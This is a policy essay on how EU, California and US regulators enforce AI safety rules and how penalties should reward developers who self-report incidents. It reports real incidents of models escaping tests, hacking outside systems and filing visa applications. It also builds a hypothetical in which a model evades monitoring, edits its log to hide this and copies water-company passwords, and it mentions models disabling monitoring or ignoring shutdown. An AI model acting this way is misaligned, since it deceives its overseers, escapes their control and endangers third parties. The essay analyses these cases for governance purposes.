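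The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case with a formal decision. It can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its binding commitments, if the required measures don't work, or if the model's risks change significantly. It can also reopen a case if its decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, so a developer that got a case closed by leaving out damaging facts would remain at risk. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

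In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This lets it contain a danger before deciding on punishment. The power requires both an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, so it doesn't cover a developer that followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model. Keeping a model off the market would also have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test and involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

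### What the AI Office has done so far

On July 30, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a European association of small technology companies complaining that Europe had answered the break-in with "silence". A day later, Commission officials said they were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Because outsiders can't see persuasion, they can easily mistake it for inaction.

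The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. MLex reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Much of the requested information concerned copyright. But some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the models' use, according to Euractiv.

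In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their models' intrusions. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

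On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

So far, the office has moved up its enforcement pyramid in order and at a reasonable pace. But its record gives developers less encouragement to disclose incidents. The Commission has questioned both Anthropic, which volunteered its incidents, and OpenAI, which had less choice, and it may open proceedings against both. It could still treat them differently when it decides on penalties, and answering questions is a much lighter burden than paying a fine.

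European law seems to have produced at least one report that California's law did not require. In September the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the hijacked German website, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), although OpenAI may have filed it only after Reuters broke the story.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned that reading in October. If a court rejected it, the Commission's larger fines and wider powers would be of little use against the kind of incident that has prompted the most concern so far. A first case is therefore risky for the Commission, but without one,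 developers will remain unsure whether the Act covers such incidents.

### California and Washington

California's attorney general has few options between a letter and a lawsuit. He can subpoena documents, as he did from OpenAI in September, but SB 53 itself only lets him sue for a civil penalty. It does not let him test a model, order a repair or make a developer's promises binding, as the Commission can. A settlement could include promises of repair, but he would have to negotiate it case by case.

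A letter can have some effect on its own. In January, Attorney General Rob Bonta sent Elon Musk's company xAI a cease-and-desist letter because its chatbot was producing sexual images of real people without their consent. The company said that month that it had added safeguards. According to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Bonta was still seeking confirmation in February that the conduct had stopped, and warned that stopping would not excuse xAI's past conduct. That is fair to the victims, but a company that expects the same penalty whether or not it cooperates has less reason to respond to the letter.

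The federal government skipped the milder steps. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*), presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The models returned 19 days later, on July 1, according to Lawfare's October analysis of the administration's AI policy.

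Accounts of the government's reasons differ. The government officially cited national security, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the decision to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that officials were pursuing a feud that began when Anthropic insisted on limits to military uses of its models, and that the model itself did not seriously alarm them. It calls the resulting system arbitrary but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

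The withdrawal showed that a government can take a leading model out of use within hours, and other developers probably noticed. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a severe sanction to make companies more compliant in this way.

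But they also expected companies to know what would trigger the sanction. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration as intervening case by case without clear rules. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for new models in early August and declined to publish it. A developer can't avoid a penalty through good conduct if nobody has told it what counts as good conduct. It may instead decide that the safest course is to stay on good terms with the White House, or to say less about what its models can do.

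### How would an unreported incident come to light?

A regulator can escalate only after it learns of a problem. When an AI system breaks into someone else's computers, the victims are the most reliable source of that information, as Hugging Face showed. But outside victims can't report an incident that stays inside the developer, such as a model switching off its own monitoring for a weekend.

Employees can see such incidents. The AI Office has a secure tool through which people who work with model developers can report violations, and a separate channel for companies that build products on the developers' models. The European Commission promises in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) to keep what they send confidential. That promise may be hard to keep in full once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, because the accused company's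 outside lawyers and experts can then normally read the documents in the file, though they may not pass them on. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever supplied it. An engineer might still hesitate to send a memo that only five colleagues had seen, because it could reveal who sent it.

California also protects some employee whistleblowers, but late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law protects safety staff, but other employees may be the first to notice an incident.

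Outside evaluators see only what a developer lets them see, unless the AI Office uses its power to demand access. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal complained of reports that the company had restricted independent auditing, and added that its newest model was harder to audit than earlier ones (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). If that trend continues, even evaluators with full access may miss more. No regulator bases inspectors at a frontier developer the way the NRC does at nuclear plants, and Illinois' compulsory audits don't begin until 2028.

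After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI concluded that voluntary reports were not enough and called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate.

The Commission's October questions suggest a cheaper way to deter concealment. Once the Commission has formally asked a company how many incidents it has had, it can fine the company for an incomplete answer if any are left out. In the earlier example with $5 million of collateral cost, an extra $19 million penalty for concealment was enough to make a public report worthwhile. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a €30 million fine would exceed that and be only a tenth of the EU's general maximum. California's $1 million would be far too small. A regulator that asks every developer the same question each quarter could therefore greatly increase the expected penalty for concealment without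 finding more incidents itself, but only if developers think they might be caught.

### What happened to a watchdog's complaints

Watchdog groups compare what developers promise with what they publish. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by not following its own safety framework.

The February accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with that rating, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and it judged that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence. Nolan (2026) reported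 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the wording did not look ambiguous to Nathan Calvin of Encode.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had evaluated the models under an older framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project said the older framework has no category for loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

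The September complaint looks stronger because it depends on whether OpenAI published the tiers, which is much easier to check. In February the two sides disagreed about what a sentence meant, and a company that writes its own rules has a good chance of winning that kind of argument. Even so, the possible fine is small. The three releases might count as three violations, or as twelve if each release's four missing tiers are counted separately, so the maximum would be $3 million or $12 million.

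The attorney general's office has not disclosed what it did with these complaints. In February it told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December it had announced no penalty under SB 53, and its November lawsuit against OpenAI, according to press accounts, rests on older, more general laws. An office has good reasons not to discuss open investigations. However, paper mills cut their violations when regulators fined a neighboring mill, and an investigation that other developers don't know about can't deter them in the same way.

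xAI has faced similar accusations. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI committed in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. This happened before SB 53 took effect.

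These groups work mainly from public documents, so they are good at finding a missing assessment but would seldom find an incident that a developer had kept secret. A regulator that relied on their complaints would hear mostly about paperwork violations, as the EPA does under its Audit Policy.

### Who would do the work?

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July, according to a Commission official whom Soares quotes. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

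Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, estimates that about 35 people work on enforcement and wants them to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Dividing 35 people among the 30 or more companies that received requests in August would leave only about one per company. If they concentrated on six developers, each would get about six people. That is more than the two resident inspectors the NRC usually has at a nuclear plant, although the enforcement staff would work from Brussels rather than on site.

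California has given less detail. Bonta told Reuters in February that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation program, and the legislature was then considering a bill that would require such a program. The Reuters report gives no headcount or budget. A lawsuit against a company as large as OpenAI could occupy a small team for years, leaving little time for the routine checks that make persuasion work.

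### Would regulators carry out the threat?

Christoph estimates that Europe's maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion, so the threat's credibility depends on whether the Commission would ever impose a fine near that size. If a company with a turnover of €10 billion believed there was even a 1% chance of receiving the maximum, its expected fine would be €3 million, about three times what it would lose if it were certain to pay California's maximum once.

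The Commission's record with online platforms gives some idea of how it will enforce AI rules. The main duties of its Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the platforms took the law more seriously anyway, which is plausible, though he offers no measurements. Touzet expects the first three to six months of AI enforcement to set the tone for years, which would give the Commission until about February.

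Fining American companies also carries a political risk. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission may find such threats harder to ignore when its legal authority is in doubt.

Governments also want things from the companies they supervise. In May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn about Anthropic's Mythos model and ask the company to make it available in the EU, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Commission still questioned Anthropic in October, but questions don't endanger access to a model, whereas an order to withdraw it would take it away from the Europeans who use it. California, by contrast, has some leverage over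 OpenAI. Bonta's office helped oversee the company's restructuring in 2025, and state authorities have told it that they have an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products.

Fear of foreign competition makes the harshest measures even harder to sustain. In late June, after Washington had restricted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, RANE warned that such limits threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese developers a victory. The administration let Anthropic's models return a few days later, though possibly for other reasons. Europe has fewer leading developers to protect, and the campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November argued that full enforcement would benefit European companies. But European businesses that depend on an American model might disagree if the Commission withdrew it.

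A threat to withdraw a leading model permanently is therefore not very credible, except after a disaster. A short suspension is more credible because it disrupts customers less and the regulator can lift it once the developer fixes the problem. A moderate fine for a false answer is also more credible, because the Commission can impose it without settling whether the Act covers research.

The small number of developers makes close supervision possible but also makes capture more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the August requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some. In its guidelines, the Commission also promises to place more trust in developers that sign the Code of Practice and to send more requests for information to those that don't. Under responsive regulation,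 this is a sensible way to treat cooperative companies. But the public doesn't know which companies the Commission spared or how good their answers were, so it can't tell whether they earned that trust.

Independent experts could check the regulator's judgment as well as the developer's. When appointing them, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. Christoph notes that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Many of them probably gained their expertise by working with developers, so the Commission may have to accept some of those ties or use less experienced evaluators.

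## How should an AI regulator respond to a self-reported incident?

A regulator that has just received an incident report can easily start with the wrong question. If it first asks how much to fine the developer, it needs proof of fault before it can act, and the danger may continue while it gathers the proof. The experience of other industries suggests a better order:

1. Contain any danger that is still present.
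2. Establish what happened.
3. Decide whether the developer broke a rule.
4. Judge how far the developer was at fault, how quickly and fully it reported, whether it has fixed the problem, and what its record looks like.
5. Choose a measure.
6. Publish what other developers can learn.

State laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). So the regulator should ask the developer at once to preserve its logs. The regulator needs records of what the model did as well as what the model wrote about it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a language model asked to explain a decision will give a plausible answer that may not be true. Outside auditors could help check the developer's account. California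 has adopted what the governor's office describes as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (CBS News).

An incident does not necessarily mean that the developer broke a rule. *Data Protection Fining Guidance*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes the same point about data breaches. If the developer broke no rule, the regulator cannot penalize it but can still ask it to fix the problem. Publication comes last so that developers can fix the weakness first, but the regulator can warn them privately much sooner.

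### Stopping a danger without punishing the developer

The regulator should base an order to stop or fix something on how dangerous the situation is, and a penalty on how badly the developer behaved, because even a careful developer can lose control of a dangerous model. Separating the two decisions also saves time. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank spent months gathering evidence before they would act, and a regulator that treats every stop order as a punishment will be under the same pressure to gather evidence first. Separation also lets developers ask for help with a model they can't control without admitting fault.

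A pause can still feel like a penalty. Suppose a developer with sales of $10 billion a year earns half of that from one model. Suspending the model for two weeks would cost it about $190 million in sales. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than the model brings in every two hours. Even a pause in internal work delays the developer relative to its rivals. A developer will take the pause into account when deciding whether to report, much as the owner of Davis-Besse feared a shutdown.

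The regulator can reduce this problem but not remove it. It can limit the order to the dangerous activity, set out what the developer must do to get it lifted, and state that it has made no finding of fault. It can also accept a developer's own pause instead of ordering one. If a developer hides an incident that later comes to light, the stop should last longer, because the regulator will have to recheck everything else the developer has told it. Hiding an incident then becomes a less reliable way to avoid a pause.

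Current law doesn't cleanly separate the two decisions. The European Commission can order emergency measures only if it sees an apparent breach, so even an urgent order implies an accusation. SB 53 doesn't give California the power to order emergency measures.

### What the law lets a regulator take into account

The EU AI Act lists self-reporting as a factor in setting some fines, but not fines on frontier developers. Article 99(7), in the Act's *Chapter XII*, applies to national authorities, which fine companies for violations such as breaking the rules on high-risk AI systems. These authorities must consider, where appropriate, how the infringement became known and whether the company notified it. The Commission fines developers of general-purpose models, including frontier developers, under Article 101. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the text as of July 2026, does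 not mention self-reporting.

| Factor | EU, Article 99(7) | EU, Article 101 | California, SB 53 | UK data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Yes | Yes | Yes, the only factor | Yes |
| Whether the company reported itself | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Only if no law required the report |
| Cooperation | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Only beyond the ordinary duty |
| Intent or negligence | Yes | Needed for any fine | Not listed | Yes |
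| Past violations | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, can raise the fine |
| Repairing the harm | Yes | Only through commitments to the Commission | Not listed | Yes |

The Commission could reward self-reporting. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it "may" impose a fine and must respect proportionality, so it can charge less or nothing. There is a precedent in EU competition law, which, like the AI Act, directs the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of an infringement. The Commission still published a notice creating a program that spares the first cartel member to come forward from a fine. With a similar notice for AI, developers would know in advance what fine to expect if they reported an incident.

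Article 99 also sets a lower maximum fine for giving authorities misleading information (1% of turnover) than for most of the underlying breaches (3%), so a company may risk less by lying than by admitting a breach. Article 101 improves on this by setting the same 3% maximum for both, but according to the economics of self-reporting, the penalty for concealment should be well above the penalty for the breach.

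In SB 53, the California Legislature tied the penalty only to the severity of the violation, though its other laws let courts consider more factors. Under the state's privacy law, a court may consider a business's good faith cooperation (Civil Code section 1798.199.90). The antitrust penalty in section 16755.1 of the Business and Professions Code has the same $1 million maximum as SB 53, but the court must weigh any relevant circumstances, including how persistent and willful the misconduct was. Because SB 53 mentions only severity, a judge might conclude that self-reporting is irrelevant. The attorney general could still publish a policy on credit for self-reporting without new legislation.

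Listing self-reporting as a factor in setting fines may achieve little, as British practice shows. UK data protection law has a factor worded almost like the one in Article 99(7). The ICO may reduce a fine if a company volunteers a violation that the ICO didn't know about, but it gives no credit for a report that the law requires, even a prompt one. If the Commission read the factor the same way, adding it to Article 101 wouldn't help a developer that reports a serious incident, because that report is compulsory.

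The ICO gives credit for limiting the harm, even after a compulsory report, and is more likely to do so if the company acted before it knew of an investigation. It has also proposed discounts on fines of up to 40% for companies that settle early, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO consults on discounts for early settlement*. So a company that hid a breach could get the same settlement discount as one that reported on time, and the report itself would earn no credit.

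The ICO gives no credit for compulsory reports because it thinks companies should obey the law without a reward. This is reasonable where violations usually come out anyway. It is less convincing for an incident inside an AI laboratory, where detection is unlikely and the developer decides whether a model's deception was serious enough to report. An AI regulator should probably give credit for compulsory reports as well as voluntary ones.

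### One incident, five responses

Suppose a large developer's unreleased model is working on an internal programming task. One Saturday it gets onto the internet through a server the developer doesn't monitor. It edits its activity log to hide this and copies working passwords for a water company's control system. On Monday an engineer notices that the log was edited and shuts the model down. Nobody has used the passwords.

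The developer concludes that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, so state law requires a report. The developer has also broken its published framework, in which it promised to monitor every internal run. In every version of the story, the immediate task is to keep the model disconnected, have the water company change its passwords, and have the developer look for other unmonitored servers.

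| Version | What the developer does | Suggested penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt report of a near miss | Reports on Wednesday, has already warned the water company, and begins repairs | None, if it completes the repairs |
| Late report | Reports after seven weeks | A fine for the delay, well below the fine for hiding the incident |
| Recklessness | Reports on Wednesday, and the report shows that a vice president had ignored two warnings about the server | A fine for the conduct, reduced because of the report |
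| Repeat | Reports promptly, promises to monitor every server, and six months later reports another escape through an unmonitored one | A fine if it never seriously attempted the repair |
| Concealment | Restores the log and says nothing until an employee goes to the attorney general eight months later | The highest available, with no credit |

A developer that reports a near miss promptly should face no fine. A small fine, such as the $200,000 in the earlier example of Kaplow and Shavell's rule, would be better in theory, but it is only 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, so the state would lose very little deterrence by waiving it. The FAA and the NRC treat many honest mistakes roughly this way and still receive plenty of reports, although the effect of leniency can't be isolated from either agency's record. The regulator should still check that the developer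 has covered the server, just as the EPA kept inspecting while it offered leniency.

Anthropic reported a milder incident in October, after California had subpoenaed OpenAI. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a model that couldn't load a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them. A fine for this would mainly have discouraged other developers from reporting similar incidents. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm, and it assigned a senior defense official to design a reporting process. Developers would have more reason to use that process if they knew what would happen to them after they reported an incident.

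The late report deserves a fine because the delay was dangerous. For seven weeks the water company relied on passwords that an AI system had copied. But the fine must leave the developer a reason to come forward after missing the deadline. If California discovered the incident on its own, the developer could owe $1 million for failing to report and $1 million for breaking its framework. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected loss from staying silent is $400,000, leaving publicity aside. If the state forgives the framework breach, a fine for lateness above that amount would make continued silence cheaper than reporting. The fine should start low and grow with each week of delay.

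The regulator should also consider the reason for the delay. A developer that was unsure whether the deception counted could have filed a provisional report, since the state laws require only a few sentences. The regulator should encourage this by not treating later corrections as evidence of dishonesty. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have less excuse for not knowing about an incident, because they must monitor news reports and incident databases and give outsiders a way to report, as the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, explains. The case for a gradually rising fine rests mostly on economic theory. Studies of polluters compared companies that reported with companies that didn't, and provide little information about how late the reports were.

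If the regulator waived the fine for a prompt report that reveals recklessness, a developer could knowingly run a serious risk and escape the fine by reporting quickly. The FAA and the NRC generally exclude deliberate violations from their most lenient treatment, and the ICO regards management approval and disregard of warnings as signs of intent. Some discount is still worthwhile. The vice president and two engineers knew about the server, and the warnings were in writing, so the matter might have had an even chance of coming out without the report. Kaplow and Shavell's formula would then halve the fine.

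The regulator also has to avoid punishing the developer for having the warnings on file, because that would discourage the internal scrutiny that Pfaff and Sanchirico wanted to protect. When it announces the penalty, the regulator should say that the penalty is for the vice president's decision. California could seek only $1 million for the framework breach, unless it relied on older laws, as it has against OpenAI. The Commission could fine the developer for failing to reduce the risk.

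The regulator should escalate after a second escape because the developer didn't fix the problem, and the regulator has to find out why. If the developer covered 200 servers and missed one, it needs help and a deadline. If it marked the work as finished without doing it, the regulator should fine it and stop giving it the benefit of the doubt. Either way, the developer should stop running capable models on any server that an outsider hasn't checked. Blundell and colleagues' findings on repairs under the Clean Air Act support this response, and the bank failures of 2023 show the harm of waiting. The regulator should still give some credit for the second report, or the developer will hide the third escape.

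California could offer leniency if the developer writes the promised repair into its published framework. Breaking the promise would then be a violation. The developer could later amend the framework, but it would have to do so in public.

The penalty for concealment should be far larger than for any of the other versions, or the credit for reporting will have little value. Under SB 53, the developer might owe $1 million for not reporting, $1 million for breaking its framework, and another $1 million if it had published a false statement about its compliance. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected loss from all three fines is $600,000. With the same chance of detection, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion that expected Europe's maximum fine would expect to lose €60 million. The evidence for a severe penalty comes mainly from the economic model and from how nuclear and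 water regulators punish falsified records. The regulator should publicize the case and say plainly that the fine is for hiding the incident, because other developers will learn from it, as the paper mills did.

If a board discovers that managers have hidden an incident and reports it before anyone else does, the regulator should treat the case as a very late report. Otherwise new managers would have a strong reason to keep hiding incidents that their predecessors concealed.

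### Rewarding honesty, gathering evidence or imposing liability

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, says he would prefer a federal law that fines developers for violating specific safety standards "while also incentivizing honest reporting of mistakes". He doesn't say how large the incentive should be or whether it should cover reckless mistakes, which are the hardest questions to settle. Specific standards would also help, because a developer that knows what counts as a violation can better judge the consequences of a report.

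Brundage also suggests insurance discounts for safer companies, and says that bounties for whistleblowers, which have worked in finance, could work for AI safety. Bounties would make concealment riskier without requiring more inspectors, but California's penalty caps would keep them small. A fifth of a $1 million penalty is $200,000, and losing their job could cost an engineer at a leading laboratory much more than that. Insurance could discourage reporting if premiums rise after every disclosure, since the regulator can't waive the increase.

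*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The report urges California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how incident reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. If these reports are valuable mainly as evidence, a regulator that scares developers into silence will lose some cases and also leave future laws based on a distorted picture.

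Several contributors changed jobs after they did the work. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The pool of experts a regulator can draw on is clearly small.

Critics of SB 53 think it requires too little of developers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, writes that the law lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, calls it a mistake that the law didn't cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

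One remedy would be strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its models cause even if it was careful and reported promptly. Victims would get compensation without having to prove what a careful developer would have done, and developers would have a reason to prevent harm that no regulator had thought of. But strict liability doesn't apply to near misses, which have no victims. Its deterrent effect also stops growing once the harm exceeds what the developer owns. A company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, even if it causes a trillion-dollar disaster. Strict liability also discourages reporting, because it increases the damages a developer may have to pay after disclosing an incident.

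These objections are a reason to keep a regulator as well as liability, but not to take compensation away from victims. The simplest compromise is to reduce only the public penalty when a developer self-reports, and leave private claims alone. Developers would still hesitate to report incidents with many victims, but those are also the most likely to be discovered anyway.

### Where the comparison with other industries breaks down

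The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, says channels for sharing AI safety information are still at an early stage and suggests learning from aviation and nuclear energy. Those industries offer good models for reporting forms and confidentiality, but their evidence on penalties is harder to apply to AI.

There are too few frontier developers to compare them the way researchers compared polluters. Mistakes also matter more, because one harsh response to an honest report could change what the whole industry expects. The EPA could make an occasional mistake with one of thousands of factories without changing what the others expected. An AI regulator therefore needs a published policy more than the EPA did, and has more reason to explain any departure from it.

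Escalation depends on there being a next time, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that AI could cause severe and potentially irreversible harm, and that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every bad outcome. A regulator should therefore increase its scrutiny after a near miss, even when it imposes no penalty. In the example, the regulator might not fine the developer that reported promptly, but still visit it every month until satisfied.

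Fault is also harder to judge with AI than in a power plant. Reed and colleagues explain that legal responsibility for an agent or a machine usually depends on which risks the company could foresee and what precautions it took. Both tests work less well for an autonomous system, because it chooses its own methods and its owner may be unable to explain them. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors may be unforeseeable. Microsoft funded their research, but their suggestion that developers share responsibility with the businesses using AI does little to favor a technology supplier.

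Judging what a careful developer should have known will get easier as incidents accumulate. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody could expect a model to break out of a test and into another company's systems. That argument is much weaker after the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Publishing the lessons of each incident helps to establish what developers should anticipate, so a regulator can fairly be stricter about the second incident of a kind than about the first.

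Some AI incidents are public before the developer says anything, as the Hugging Face break-in was. The studies of polluters concern violations that might have stayed hidden, so they offer little guidance here. The developer can no longer earn credit for revealing the incident, but it can reveal causes, ignored alarms and related events that nobody else knows about. The regulator should base any credit on those disclosures. OpenAI would then deserve more credit for its later account of the alerts than for its first statement.

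AI agents also work much faster than inspectors. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene when necessary. An NRC inspector can return next week to look at a pump, but an agent with stolen passwords may do its damage in an hour. The developer will usually have to contain the danger before the regulator has read the report. Regulators can check in advance that the developer can shut its models down.

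### Automatic triggers

For the most serious incidents, legislators could decide the first response in advance, as Congress did for banks with prompt corrective action. This automatic response should be limited to containment, because a fixed rule cannot determine fault. For example, if a model kept running after staff tried to shut it down, the law could require the developer to disconnect every copy and call the regulator within an hour. The developer and the regulator would then not have to decide during an emergency whether the incident was serious enough to require these steps.

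Developers' own promises are a weak substitute for enforceable rules because a company can withdraw them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from its commitments to pause, and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also recommends that OpenAI stop allowing its leaders to override its safety advisory group.

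A trigger works only if somebody can tell that the event has happened. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends setting escalation points according to who can observe which data, and when. Outsiders can see a death or a break-in at a water company, but the developer may be the only one who knows that a model has ignored a shutdown command. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" would be a poor trigger because a developer could debate for weeks whether it had happened.

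The response also has to suit the danger. Suspending a developer's service makes sense if people are using a model it sells to the public to attack hospitals. But if thieves have copied the model's weights, a suspension doesn't affect the stolen copy, so the automatic step should be to warn the government and other likely targets.

A three-day suspension over a false alarm would cost the developer that earns $5 billion a year from one model about $41 million in sales. If a triggering event has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to $100 billion of damage that the suspension would prevent, the expected benefit is $100 million and the suspension is worthwhile. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected benefit is $10 million and the suspension costs more than it saves. Nobody can estimate such chances well, which is a reason to keep the list of triggers short and revise it often. Bommasani and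 colleagues likewise call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want ways to update them.

Developers will also have a reason to avoid measuring whatever would trigger an automatic pause, much as Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk models when they gave unwelcome results. A short pause gives them less reason to do this than a long one. The law could end the pause after 72 hours unless the regulator gave written reasons to extend it, and could require a much longer pause if the developer had hidden the event.
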